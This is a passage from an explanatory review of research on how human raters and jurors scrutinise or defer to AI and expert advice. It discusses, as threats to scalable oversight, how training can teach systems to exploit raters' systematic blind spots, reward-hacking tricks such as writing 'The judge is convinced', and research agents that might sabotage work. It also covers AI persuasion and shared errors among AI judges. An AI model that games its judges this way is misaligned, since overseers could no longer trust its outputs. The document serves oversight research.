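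When the AI had picked the wrong ingredient, people followed it 64% of the time with the ordinary displays and 48% with the forcing designs. When it had picked the right one, they agreed with it about 72% and 67% of the time, respectively, as estimated from the paper's averages. The forcing designs therefore reduced acceptance of wrong advice by 16 points and acceptance of right advice by roughly five, so people became better at telling right advice from wrong, although the five-point figure is only an estimate.

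The forcing designs made almost no difference to accuracy. Participants identified the right ingredient 57% of the time with them and 56% with the ordinary displays. With a more accurate assistant, the same changes in how often people reject its advice would reduce accuracy. If raters received 900 right verdicts and 100 wrong ones, they would catch 16 more errors but reject 45 more right verdicts.

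People using the forcing designs still often over-relied on the AI. On questions where the AI was wrong, they found the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 49% for people who had no AI. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment can't show that answering first works better than waiting.

Answering first may also make people more willing to seek good advice. In *Thinking Twice*, Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026) gave 130 people two well-known puzzles that tempt many into a wrong answer. Some could immediately ask ChatGPT any of three ready-made questions, and they solved 48.8% of the puzzles. Others had the option of answering alone first. They solved 38.5% on that attempt and 66.7% after they could consult ChatGPT. They also asked ChatGPT about twice as many questions as the first group. But ChatGPT's answers were always right, so anyone who always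 followed them would have scored 100%, and the trial can't show whether answering first protects people from bad advice.

People who commit to an answer may also cling to it. In the datasets that Berger and colleagues examined, when the AI was correct and a person's first answer differed, the person switched only about a third of the time. Giving a first answer also doesn't reliably protect people from a wrong AI. The freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' study gave their own estimates before they saw GPT-4's answers, but still became more confident in its mistakes as they researched them.

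In *The Intuitive-Override Model*, DeMichele, Comfort and colleagues (2021) recommend a similar sequence for judges, who would form a first impression of a defendant and then use a risk score to question it. They based this on psychological theory and interviews with judges, but did not test it. Most of the judges in Angelova and colleagues' study instead overrode the score when they disagreed with it, and usually made worse decisions as a result.

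### Making advice easier to check

A designer can also make checking easier instead of demanding more effort. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested this in five experiments with 731 people. Participants had to work out which of four exits a maze led to, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw the AI's route as a highlighted line, so they could spot a mistake where the line crossed a wall. Others read the route as a list of turns.

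The highlighted line reduced acceptance of wrong answers on the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares. It made no detectable difference on the smaller ones, perhaps because solving those took little more effort than checking the line. The written directions worked no better than no explanation. In a small follow-up, the line turned blue after it crossed a wall, and the 15 people who saw this version never accepted a wrong answer.

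Accuracy on the largest mazes also rose with the highlighted line. Because the AI was usually right, distrust would be unlikely to cause that rise, so the line seems to have helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. But mazes are an unusually favourable case because every wrong route visibly broke a rule, while a chatbot can defend a false claim with an explanation that contains no obvious mistake.

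Showing people an AI's full explanation seems to help more than showing them part of it so that they work harder to understand it. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025), Sander de Jong and colleagues asked 264 people to find the shortest paths through networks and 210 people to correct short texts. People who saw part of the AI's explanation accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw none, but those who saw the full explanation did better still.

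The form of the explanation also matters in tasks other than puzzles. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) reports that in an experiment on educational tutoring decisions, the AI's written reasoning increased over-reliance but highlighting had no significant effect. In Jain and colleagues' study, fact-checkers likewise did better with quotations alone than with quotations plus the AI's reasoning and verdict.

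Designers can also make it harder to reject advice, sometimes without meaning to. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly copied from tables of companies' greenhouse gas emissions. Half of them had to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected one. This requirement made them reject fewer wrong figures than the other half, but also fewer right ones, and their accuracy hardly changed.

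Participants in Beck and colleagues' study noticed 82% of the errors where the AI got a digit wrong, but only 31% of those they needed to understand the reporting rules to spot. Putting the evidence next to the claim makes the first kind of error easier to find, but it will do little for the second kind if the rater doesn't know what to look for.

### Warnings and instructions

A warning is easy to add, but people may ignore it. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) compared disclaimers on financial, medical and AI-generated information, and found that those on AI content did little to reduce trust. When asked how much a disclaimer had influenced them, people who saw a banner at the top of the AI content gave about the same answers as people who saw no disclaimer. Some participants took a disclaimer as a sign that the AI was honest about its limits, and one said it made them more confident in the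 information.

Warnings may work better when they appear at the moment of risk. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that tried to manipulate them. For some of them, a second AI monitored the conversation and displayed a warning when it detected manipulation. People followed the manipulative advice 71.7% of the time without warnings and 53.7% of the time with them. A third group also had to write a reply to each warning, and their results did not differ detectably from those of people who got no warnings.

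Each group had only 30 people, so the contrast between the two kinds of warning is uncertain. More importantly, the experiment measured how people responded to manipulative advice but not whether the warnings also put them off good advice. The people who resisted more did not report noticing more manipulation, so they may have been deferring to the second AI. That AI agreed with the researchers' script only about 80% of the time during the study. The paper calls such a monitor a second layer of persuasion and recommends that it be independently audited.

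Courts have long relied on warnings in judges' instructions to jurors. The New Jersey instruction on eyewitnesses lowered convictions by the same 14 percentage points whether the identification was weak or strong, so it clearly increased distrust without improving scrutiny.

### Lessons for jurors, judges and doctors

The 24-slide lesson on eyewitness evidence that Papailiou and colleagues describe did much better. It made students more willing to convict when testimony was strong and less willing when it was weak.

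One possible reason is that the students saw the lesson before they read about the trial, so they could apply it to each piece of evidence as they went. Judges usually instruct jurors near the end of a trial, when many have already formed a view. Mock jurors and students in different experiments may also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that a lesson always works better than an instruction.

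A lesson about eyewitnesses also covers a narrow subject, with a short list of things to look for, such as lighting, distance and how the police ran the line-up. Judges need much broader knowledge to assess scientific research. In the Association for Psychological Science's overview, Kovera mentions research in which advanced law students were much worse at evaluating statistics and research methods than advanced graduate students in psychology. This suggests that long training works, although people who are good at statistics may also be more likely to choose psychology. She points out that many doctoral programmes devote semester-long courses to these skills, which is far more time than most judges could spare.

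People with general training in AI can still be misled by its mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six fictional patients and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. About 70% consulted them, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

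Doctors who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning. Those who received recommendations with deliberate errors for three of the six patients scored 73.3%. If the errors affected scores only for those three patients, those scores fell by about 23 points. All the doctors had taken the course, so the trial can't show how much worse they would have done without it.

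### Feedback and planted errors

People can notice that an assistant is wrong without trusting it less afterwards. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), some participants had an assistant that argued for true claims and others had one that argued for false claims. The false claims were less persuasive. But when participants weren't told the right answers, both groups trusted their assistants equally on the final question. The researchers suggest that people were sure enough to keep their own answer, but not sure enough to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

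A developer can provide the missing feedback by planting errors in the advice raters receive and telling them afterwards whether they caught each one. The feedback seems essential. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, the AI's first three figures were all correct for some participants and all wrong for others, and nobody told them which. The accuracy of those figures had no meaningful effect on how participants treated the next seven.

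Airport security software similarly inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and then tells the screener whether she spotted them. In laboratory versions of this search, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found that people missed far more targets when targets were rare. They had become readier to answer "nothing there", rather than worse at telling targets from harmless objects. Short practice sessions with many targets and full feedback corrected this, and the correction lasted through later periods with few targets and no feedback.

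That correction is a scepticism effect, since it makes people more willing to flag problems without making them better at detecting errors. It could still be useful if raters have grown too trusting, as may well happen with an assistant that is right 99% of the time. Planted errors might also teach raters what the assistant's mistakes look like, but only if they resemble its real mistakes, and a developer can plant only errors it already knows how to recognise.

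### Holding people responsible

Raters may check more carefully if they have to answer for their mistakes. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (2000) found that people made fewer errors with an automated aid when they expected to account for their accuracy or overall performance.

Paying people for accuracy is a mild version of the same idea. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) describes five experiments in which an AI's advice was usually wrong. When the researchers paid for accuracy, people asked for the advice less often, overrode it more and gave more right answers. But because the advice was usually wrong, distrusting it without examining it more carefully would also have raised their scores.

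Other studies of payment have had mixed results. Vasconcelos and colleagues' participants accepted fewer wrong exits when solving a maze correctly earned them 50 cents rather than one cent. Beck and colleagues offered a bonus of 75 pence to the most accurate tenth of participants, but it made no meaningful difference. Perhaps people thought they had little chance of winning it, or were already doing their best. Jain and colleagues' bonus experiment suggested that money can't help much once an argument has persuaded someone.

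A supervisor can instead ask people to justify how they reached a decision. In experiments without AI, Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates (1996) found that people judged better when they had to justify their method than when they had to answer only for their results. Someone who must answer for results may try to avoid whichever mistake will get her into trouble. Kentucky's judges may have followed the official recommendation to avoid that kind of trouble.

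Making raters answer for their method also suits scalable oversight better than making them answer for their results. A developer can judge a rater's results only on questions whose answers it knows, but it can ask her how she checked any answer. She may, however, learn to write plausible justifications for accepting the assistant's verdict. The written replies in the *AI Watchdog* experiment didn't help people, although nobody was going to judge those replies.

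### Assistants with a political slant

An assistant that people have reason to argue with may keep them more alert than a neutral one. *Biased AI Improves Human Decision-Making But Reduces Trust* (2025) reports randomised trials in which 2,500 people evaluated information with the help of either a neutral or a politically partisan version of GPT-4o. Those with a partisan assistant performed better, engaged more and showed less bias in their evaluations. The benefits were larger when the assistant's politics opposed their own.

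However, people trusted the partisan assistants less and overrated the neutral ones. When they used two assistants, slanted to either side of their own views, the gap between perceived and actual helpfulness disappeared.

The paper's summary doesn't give separate acceptance rates for right and wrong advice. Participants performed better while trusting the assistant less, which suggests they didn't just become more sceptical in general, but they may have improved by thinking harder about the material rather than by judging the advice better. The method also depends on the subject, because most people can recognise and correct for a political slant but would have more trouble doing so with slanted advice about surgery.

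Buçinca and colleagues similarly found that participants who trusted the AI less, or liked the design less, tended to do better when the AI was wrong. Participants also rated the forcing designs as more complex. A developer that chose its tools based on raters' preferences might therefore pick the ones that encourage the most deference.

### Do the gains survive a heavy workload?

Most of these experiments take less than an hour, whereas a professional rater may judge hundreds of answers a day. There is some evidence that pressure makes people less resistant to advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made their own assessments and then saw an AI's. On average they moved about halfway towards the AI's assessment, whether or not this made them more accurate, and they moved further under time pressure. *Who Does What?* (2026) notes that some studies found forcing designs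 made automation bias worse, and mentions "alert fatigue", in which doctors who see too many warnings stop paying attention to them.

The objection is strongest against interventions that add work. Raters can easily resent a compulsory wait, and those in a hurry can guess when asked for a first answer. Making checking easier should remain more effective, because it saves raters effort when they have little to spare. Vasconcelos and colleagues' highlighted routes helped only on the hardest mazes, which fits this prediction, although solving a hard maze differs from working a long shift.

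Developers can also reserve time-consuming interventions for the cases where the assistant is least confident. A 30-second wait on all 1,918 sentences in Jain and colleagues' study would add 16 hours to one rater's work. Limiting the wait to the 280 sentences where the assistant was least confident would add only two hours and 20 minutes. This would not address the assistant's confident mistakes, so developers would still need to check a random sample of the remaining sentences.

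None of these experiments followed raters through months of routine work, so they don't show how long the gains last. Judges in Kentucky gradually returned to their old habits after the state introduced its recommendations. A developer could check whether raters do the same by planting errors in the assistant's advice and measuring how many the raters accept each month. The developer would also need to measure how much correct advice they accept, or it might mistake growing distrust for better scrutiny.

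In the table, "unclear" means that results conflict or that researchers did not measure responses to both right and wrong advice.

| Intervention | Effect on scrutiny | Main result or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Answering first, waiting or asking for advice | Small sensitivity effect | No gain in overall accuracy |
| Highlights that make errors visible | Sensitivity effect | Only on hard mazes |
| Quotations without a verdict | Sensitivity effect | No detectable gain with more experienced raters |
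| Written reasoning with a verdict | Little or no effect | People accept more advice, right and wrong |
| Extra work to reject advice | No effect | People accept more advice, right and wrong |
| Sending people only uncertain cases | Untested | Raises accuracy by dividing the work |
| General disclaimers | No effect | Readers ignore them or find them reassuring |
| Warnings at the moment of risk | Unclear | Less manipulative advice followed; good advice not measured |
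| New Jersey eyewitness instruction | Scepticism effect | Convictions fell equally on strong and weak evidence |
| Short lesson on eyewitness evidence | Sensitivity effect | Narrow subject, student participants |
| Scientific training for judges | Unclear | Long courses seem to help students |
| AI course for doctors | Unclear | Trained doctors still followed errors |
| An examiner's test results | Sensitivity effect | Separates good examiners from bad, not one examiner's right and wrong matches |
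| Feedback on an assistant's answers | Unclear | Without it, people kept trusting a bad assistant |
| Planted errors with feedback | Scepticism effect | Evidence comes from visual search |
| Payment for accuracy | Unclear | Results conflict |
| Having to justify results or methods | Unclear | Fewer automation errors; justifying methods worked better without AI |
| Politically slanted assistants | Unclear | Better performance, lower trust |
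| Opposing expert witnesses | Mostly a scepticism effect | A visual demonstration produced a sensitivity effect |
| Debate between AIs | Sensitivity effect compared with assigned consultancy | No clear overall gain over open consultancy |
| Voting among raters | No effect on each rater | Small gain if their mistakes differ |

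## How far evidence from courts applies to overseeing AI

Evidence from courts is relevant to overseeing AI because jurors and raters must both decide how far to trust an adviser who knows more than they do. But a juror hears a few experts and helps reach one verdict, while a rater may use the same assistant for months, and a developer may train the overseen system on her verdicts. Several differences between the two settings should make raters more deferential than jurors, though a few give developers ways to improve scrutiny that courts don't have.

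### The gap in ability

AI assistants improve every few months, whereas expert witnesses don't become much more capable from one decade to the next. Raters also stay much the same, so as their assistant gets better, they can improve on fewer of its verdicts and have more reason to accept the rest.

The assistant's mistakes may also become stranger. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) consider what could go wrong if developers use AI agents to research how to make AI safe. They expect agents to make "alien" mistakes that human reviewers don't think to look for. An agent might write a test for whether a model is secretly pursuing its own goals and name the file "scheming_test.py", so the model can tell that it is being tested. Mock jurors noticed missing control groups probably because many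 already knew what a control group was for, but that kind of familiarity won't help reviewers notice mistakes that people don't make.

Deference is also riskier when the adviser is an AI. An expert who lies under oath can go to prison, and a careless one can lose her reputation. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues point out that AI systems lack the social norms and institutions that make it safe enough to delegate work to people.

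### Persuasion

An assistant may also be more persuasive than any expert witness. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people discussed British policy issues by text with either an AI or a human. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, who chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win £1,000. The debaters moved people's views by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI moved them by 4.6 points more.

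The AI seems to have won by saying more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to the length and speed of human replies, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. People were also bad at noticing falsehoods. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and how much people suspected their partner of making things up was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were inaccurate.

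These results may overstate the danger for raters. The participants gave opinions on policy rather than judging questions with a known answer, and they heard only one side. None of the human persuaders was an expert witness, and jurors usually hear experts in person. The AI's effect also shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months, though this would not help a rater who gives her verdict immediately. If the persuasion comes from quantity, developers could simply limit how much the assistant writes.

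### Rare errors and long shifts

Jurors know that the two sides disagree, so they expect somebody to be wrong. A rater whose assistant is right 99% of the time will usually find no errors, which may make her more likely to miss the few that occur. Wolfe and colleagues found this prevalence effect in visual search, where people missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare.

This can happen to someone who is trying hard. Suppose each piece of advice strikes a rater as more or less suspicious, and wrong advice looks more suspicious on average by two standard deviations (d′ = 2). She rejects advice that is more suspicious than some threshold. If a share π of the advice is wrong, and she wants to make as few mistakes as possible, her best threshold is

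threshold = d′/2 + ln[(1 − π)/π] / d′

measured in standard deviations above the average for right advice.

| Share of advice that is wrong | Best threshold | Wrong advice she accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 16% |
| 10% | 2.1 | 54% |
| 1% | 3.3 | 90% |

The rater is equally good at telling right advice from wrong in every row. She accepts more wrong advice in the lower rows because, when errors are rare, most advice that looks suspicious is right. To keep her catching errors, a developer has to make a missed error matter more to her than a needless rejection. Real raters surely don't calculate a threshold, and reading an argument may differ from searching an image. But the calculation shows that even a conscientious rater has a reason to become less vigilant when errors are rare.

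Raters also have less time than jurors. In the first experiment by Jain and colleagues, unassisted raters judged about 25 sentences an hour, while a jury may spend days on a single dispute. Bowkis and colleagues expect the time pressure to grow, because AI agents can produce research faster than people can review it.

### Assistants that share the system's mistakes

In court, the opposing sides hire different experts. But an AI developer may use an assistant trained on much the same data as the system being overseen, or even a copy of that system, and the two may then make the same mistakes.

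Suppose a system answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 100 wrong. An assistant answers the same questions, also gets 100 wrong, and approves the system's answer whenever the two agree. The table shows what happens if their errors are independent, if 60 are on the same questions, and if all 100 are.

| Errors in common | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | Answers approved | Approved answers that are wrong |
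|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (independent) | 90 | 90 | 820 | 1.2% |
| 60 | 40 | 40 | 920 | 6.5% |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 10% |

The assistant's verdicts are 90% accurate in every row, so its accuracy score would not reveal whether it shares errors with the AI it checks. If the two systems' errors are independent, the assistant's approval cuts the chance that an answer is wrong from 10% to 1.2%. If their errors are identical, the rater sees them agree every time, but the chance that an answer is wrong stays at 10%.

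Researchers can measure this overlap by comparing how often two models are right or wrong together (c<sub>obs</sub>) with how often they would be by chance (c<sub>exp</sub>):

k = (c<sub>obs</sub> − c<sub>exp</sub>) / (1 − c<sub>exp</sub>)

Two independent models that are each 90% accurate would both be right or both be wrong on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of questions. For the models in the middle row, that figure is 92%, so k is 0.10/0.18, or about 0.56.

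*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) refined this measure so that two models count as similar only if they give the same wrong answer. Among 130 language models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even though the researchers compared only models from different developers. AI judges also gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, after adjusting for those models' accuracy. These results are correlations from models that are now old, but newer research on panels of AI judges is consistent with them.

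If the errors of n judges have a correlation of ρ, a standard approximation treats them as worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimated ρ at between 0.66 and 0.97 for panels made from a single model. At 0.7, nine judges are worth about 1.4. Mixing models from different families did not make their errors independent either. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) puts the value of nine AI judges at about two votes.

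Some of this overlap is harmless, since all judges do worse on hard questions. But a panel helps little if its members make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 83 cases in which one judging model was confidently wrong. In 82 of them, the median verdict of three other AI judges was the same wrong answer. A rater who saw those three verdicts would probably take them as confirmation, since people in Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment readily followed advisers who agreed.

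### When training targets the judge

Reinforcement learning rewards an AI system for whatever its judges accept, roughly as if a witness were trained on thousands of verdicts from the same jury. Courts have only a weak version of this problem, in that lawyers may prefer to hire experts who have persuaded earlier juries.

Suppose a system's answers contain 50 obvious errors and 50 subtle ones. Raters catch 90% of the obvious errors and 20% of the subtle ones, or 55 of the 100. Training then removes 45 of the obvious errors, because they lower the system's reward, and leaves the subtle ones. Raters now catch 14 or 15 of the 55 remaining errors, or about 26%. The share they catch has roughly halved, although they are as good as before at catching each kind of error. It could fall further if the system learns to make more subtle errors because they help its answers win approval.

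Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, explain which human errors matter most here. They sketch a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting, for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. The developer would train the agent through debate, so that honest answers earn the most reward, and keep training it while it is in use. They say nobody can yet make this argument convincingly, and they expect good human judgement to be among the hardest parts to secure.

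Random mistakes by judges should average out over many debates. If judges pick the wrong side 20% of the time at random, an honest debater still wins 80% of debates, so training favours honesty. But if judges reliably fall for a certain kind of false argument, a dishonest debater wins wherever that argument is available, and further training teaches the system to use it more. Buhl and colleagues therefore propose testing judges in trial debates on questions with known answers, such as mathematics. They note that judges who do well on these may do badly on questions nobody can verify, and that it is unclear how small a systematic error has to be to be acceptable.

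Irving (2025) argues in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* that a low average error rate is not enough. If people answer only 1% of ordinary questions wrongly, debaters that have learned which ones could steer the argument towards them. If half the questions that reach the judge come from that 1%, she will be wrong about half the time. Irving proposes letting the debater who attacks a claim overrule the judge on a small fraction of possible questions. The other debater can then win only with an argument that would survive a few wrong answers from the judge.

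The computer scientist Wei Dai asked how anyone could work out the right fraction when nobody knows the correct answers. Irving replied that larger teams with more expertise and time could sometimes provide better answers for comparison. Otherwise, developers could raise the fraction until the system stops making progress and then lower it slightly, though he conceded that this "isn't amazing".

People have predictable weaknesses that a system could learn. In the debate experiment by Liu and colleagues, judges sided about 63% of the time with a debater who exploited a cognitive bias. Recognising the bias didn't seem to protect them, as eight of the 13 judges whose comments alluded to it still chose that debater. Those who found a flaw in the reasoning did better, and only nine of 19 chose that debater, but the numbers are too small to be sure.

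The direct evidence that training exploits such weaknesses comes mostly from AI judges. When Kenton and colleagues trained a model against a weak AI judge without a critic, it learned tricks such as writing "The judge is convinced". Zhou (*More Convincing, Not More Correct*, 2026) found that training a model against its own verdicts made its answers more convincing but no more correct. AI judges may be easy to exploit because their errors tend to go one way. In 14 of the 20 settings in Elasky and colleagues' experiments, at least 70% of the judges' errors were approvals of wrong answers. People may be harder to fool with a line like "The judge is convinced", but they are slower and more expensive to replace once a system has learned what they miss.

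### Advantages that courts lack

Courts seldom learn whether a verdict was right. Timothy Durham's case was an exception, because a new test exposed the mistaken DNA match against him. Even when courts do find out, jurors can hardly learn from it because they serve only briefly.

A developer can mix questions with known answers into a rater's ordinary work, score her on them, and tell her which ones she missed. It can also keep the raters who are best at catching errors and assign each one subjects she knows. Courts could not select jurors this way without giving up the idea of a jury of ordinary citizens. In the fact-checking study, raters' unassisted accuracy rose with experience.

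Developers can also combine the verdicts of many raters, but people share mistakes too. If each of Jain and colleagues' raters had a 75.1% chance of being right on every sentence, independently of the others, a majority of five would have been right about 90% of the time. The majority was actually right 80.6% of the time, presumably because some sentences misled most people. AISI lists how to weight judges' responses among its research problems, and developers could base the weights on judges' records on questions with known answers.

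Human panels may still be more useful than one would expect from their accuracy, because people's mistakes differ somewhat from an AI's. For this reason, routing uncertain sentences to people helped in a way that adding another copy of the assistant would not have, even though the assistant was more accurate overall.

Known answers exist only for questions that somebody has been able to answer, so these advantages are greatest where oversight is easiest. As a partial solution, Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing raters on questions that specialists can judge reliably but the raters cannot. A developer could then see whether an assistant helps people judge work beyond their own ability, but not whether the same help works on questions that even specialists cannot judge reliably.

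### Where each prediction should hold

The differences between courts and AI oversight suggest that the same rater will accept some advice without checking it, override some and scrutinise some well, depending on the conditions.

| Conditions | Likely behaviour | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar subject; a fluent argument with a verdict; no feedback | Rubber-stamping | Freelancers researching surgery and Lojban |
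| An assistant that is almost always right; long shifts | Rubber-stamping | Visual search |
| A subject on which the rater has her own impressions; advice in the form of a number | Overriding good advice | Fact-checkers shown a probability; judges shown risk scores |
| One choice exposes the rater to more blame | Whatever protects her, whether or not the advice is right | Bail decisions in Kentucky |
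| Errors that leave something checkable; evidence without a verdict; feedback | Calibrated scrutiny | Fact-checkers shown quotations; large mazes with highlighted routes |

The first and third rows are based on experiments close to the work of AI raters. The second is more speculative because it extrapolates from searching images to working with a nearly perfect assistant. The fourth probably applies more to a company's safety staff, who may have to explain why they delayed a product or approved a dangerous one, than to anonymous online workers.

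In the last row, calibrated scrutiny is feasible rather than likely because each condition helped only some people in some experiments. Calibrated scrutiny also requires an assistant that makes different mistakes from the system being overseen. If both misread a source in the same way, the assistant may not show the rater the passage that contradicts their reading.

In all these cases, training should make raters accept more wrong answers, because the errors that survive training are the ones raters miss. A developer could test this by having the same raters judge a mixture of errors from before and after training, without telling them which is which. If they catch fewer of the later errors, the system has probably adapted to the raters. A developer who compared only monthly averages might mistake this for the raters becoming careless.

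### Isn't it correct to defer to a better judge?

Someone might accept all of this and still argue that the deference researchers complain about is sensible. If a rater is right 75% of the time on her own and her assistant is right 90% of the time, she should usually follow it. If she can't tell which of its verdicts are wrong, rejecting some of them will make her less accurate.

The objection is right for a single routine verdict. It also implies that the developer should stop paying the rater to approve those verdicts and assign her to work where she adds something. But it assumes the 90% figure is correct and applies to the question in front of her. The figure comes from questions with known answers, and it may become outdated as training teaches the overseen system to produce errors that the assistant approves.

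Somebody also has to measure the assistant's accuracy without deferring to it. Suppose it is really right 90% of the time, and a developer asks people to check its verdicts. If they see the verdicts first, they might accept all the right ones and 70% of the wrong ones. The developer would then record an accuracy of

0.90 + 0.10 × 0.70 = 97%

This inflated figure would justify even more deference. If the checkers accepted everything, any assistant would score 100%. People who measure reliability therefore need to reach their own answers before seeing the assistant's, even if they are less accurate than the assistant on average. The developer then needs to investigate the disagreements instead of assuming that either side is right.

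The objection is weakest when the question is whether an AI system can be trusted. Recchia and colleagues worry that even highly trained judges may assume that a system competent in many fields must also be competent at the task, or aligned with the goal, that they are evaluating. A good record on contract law or surgery gives a rater a reason to accept the system's next answer in that field, but much less reason to accept its assurance that a copy of itself is safe.
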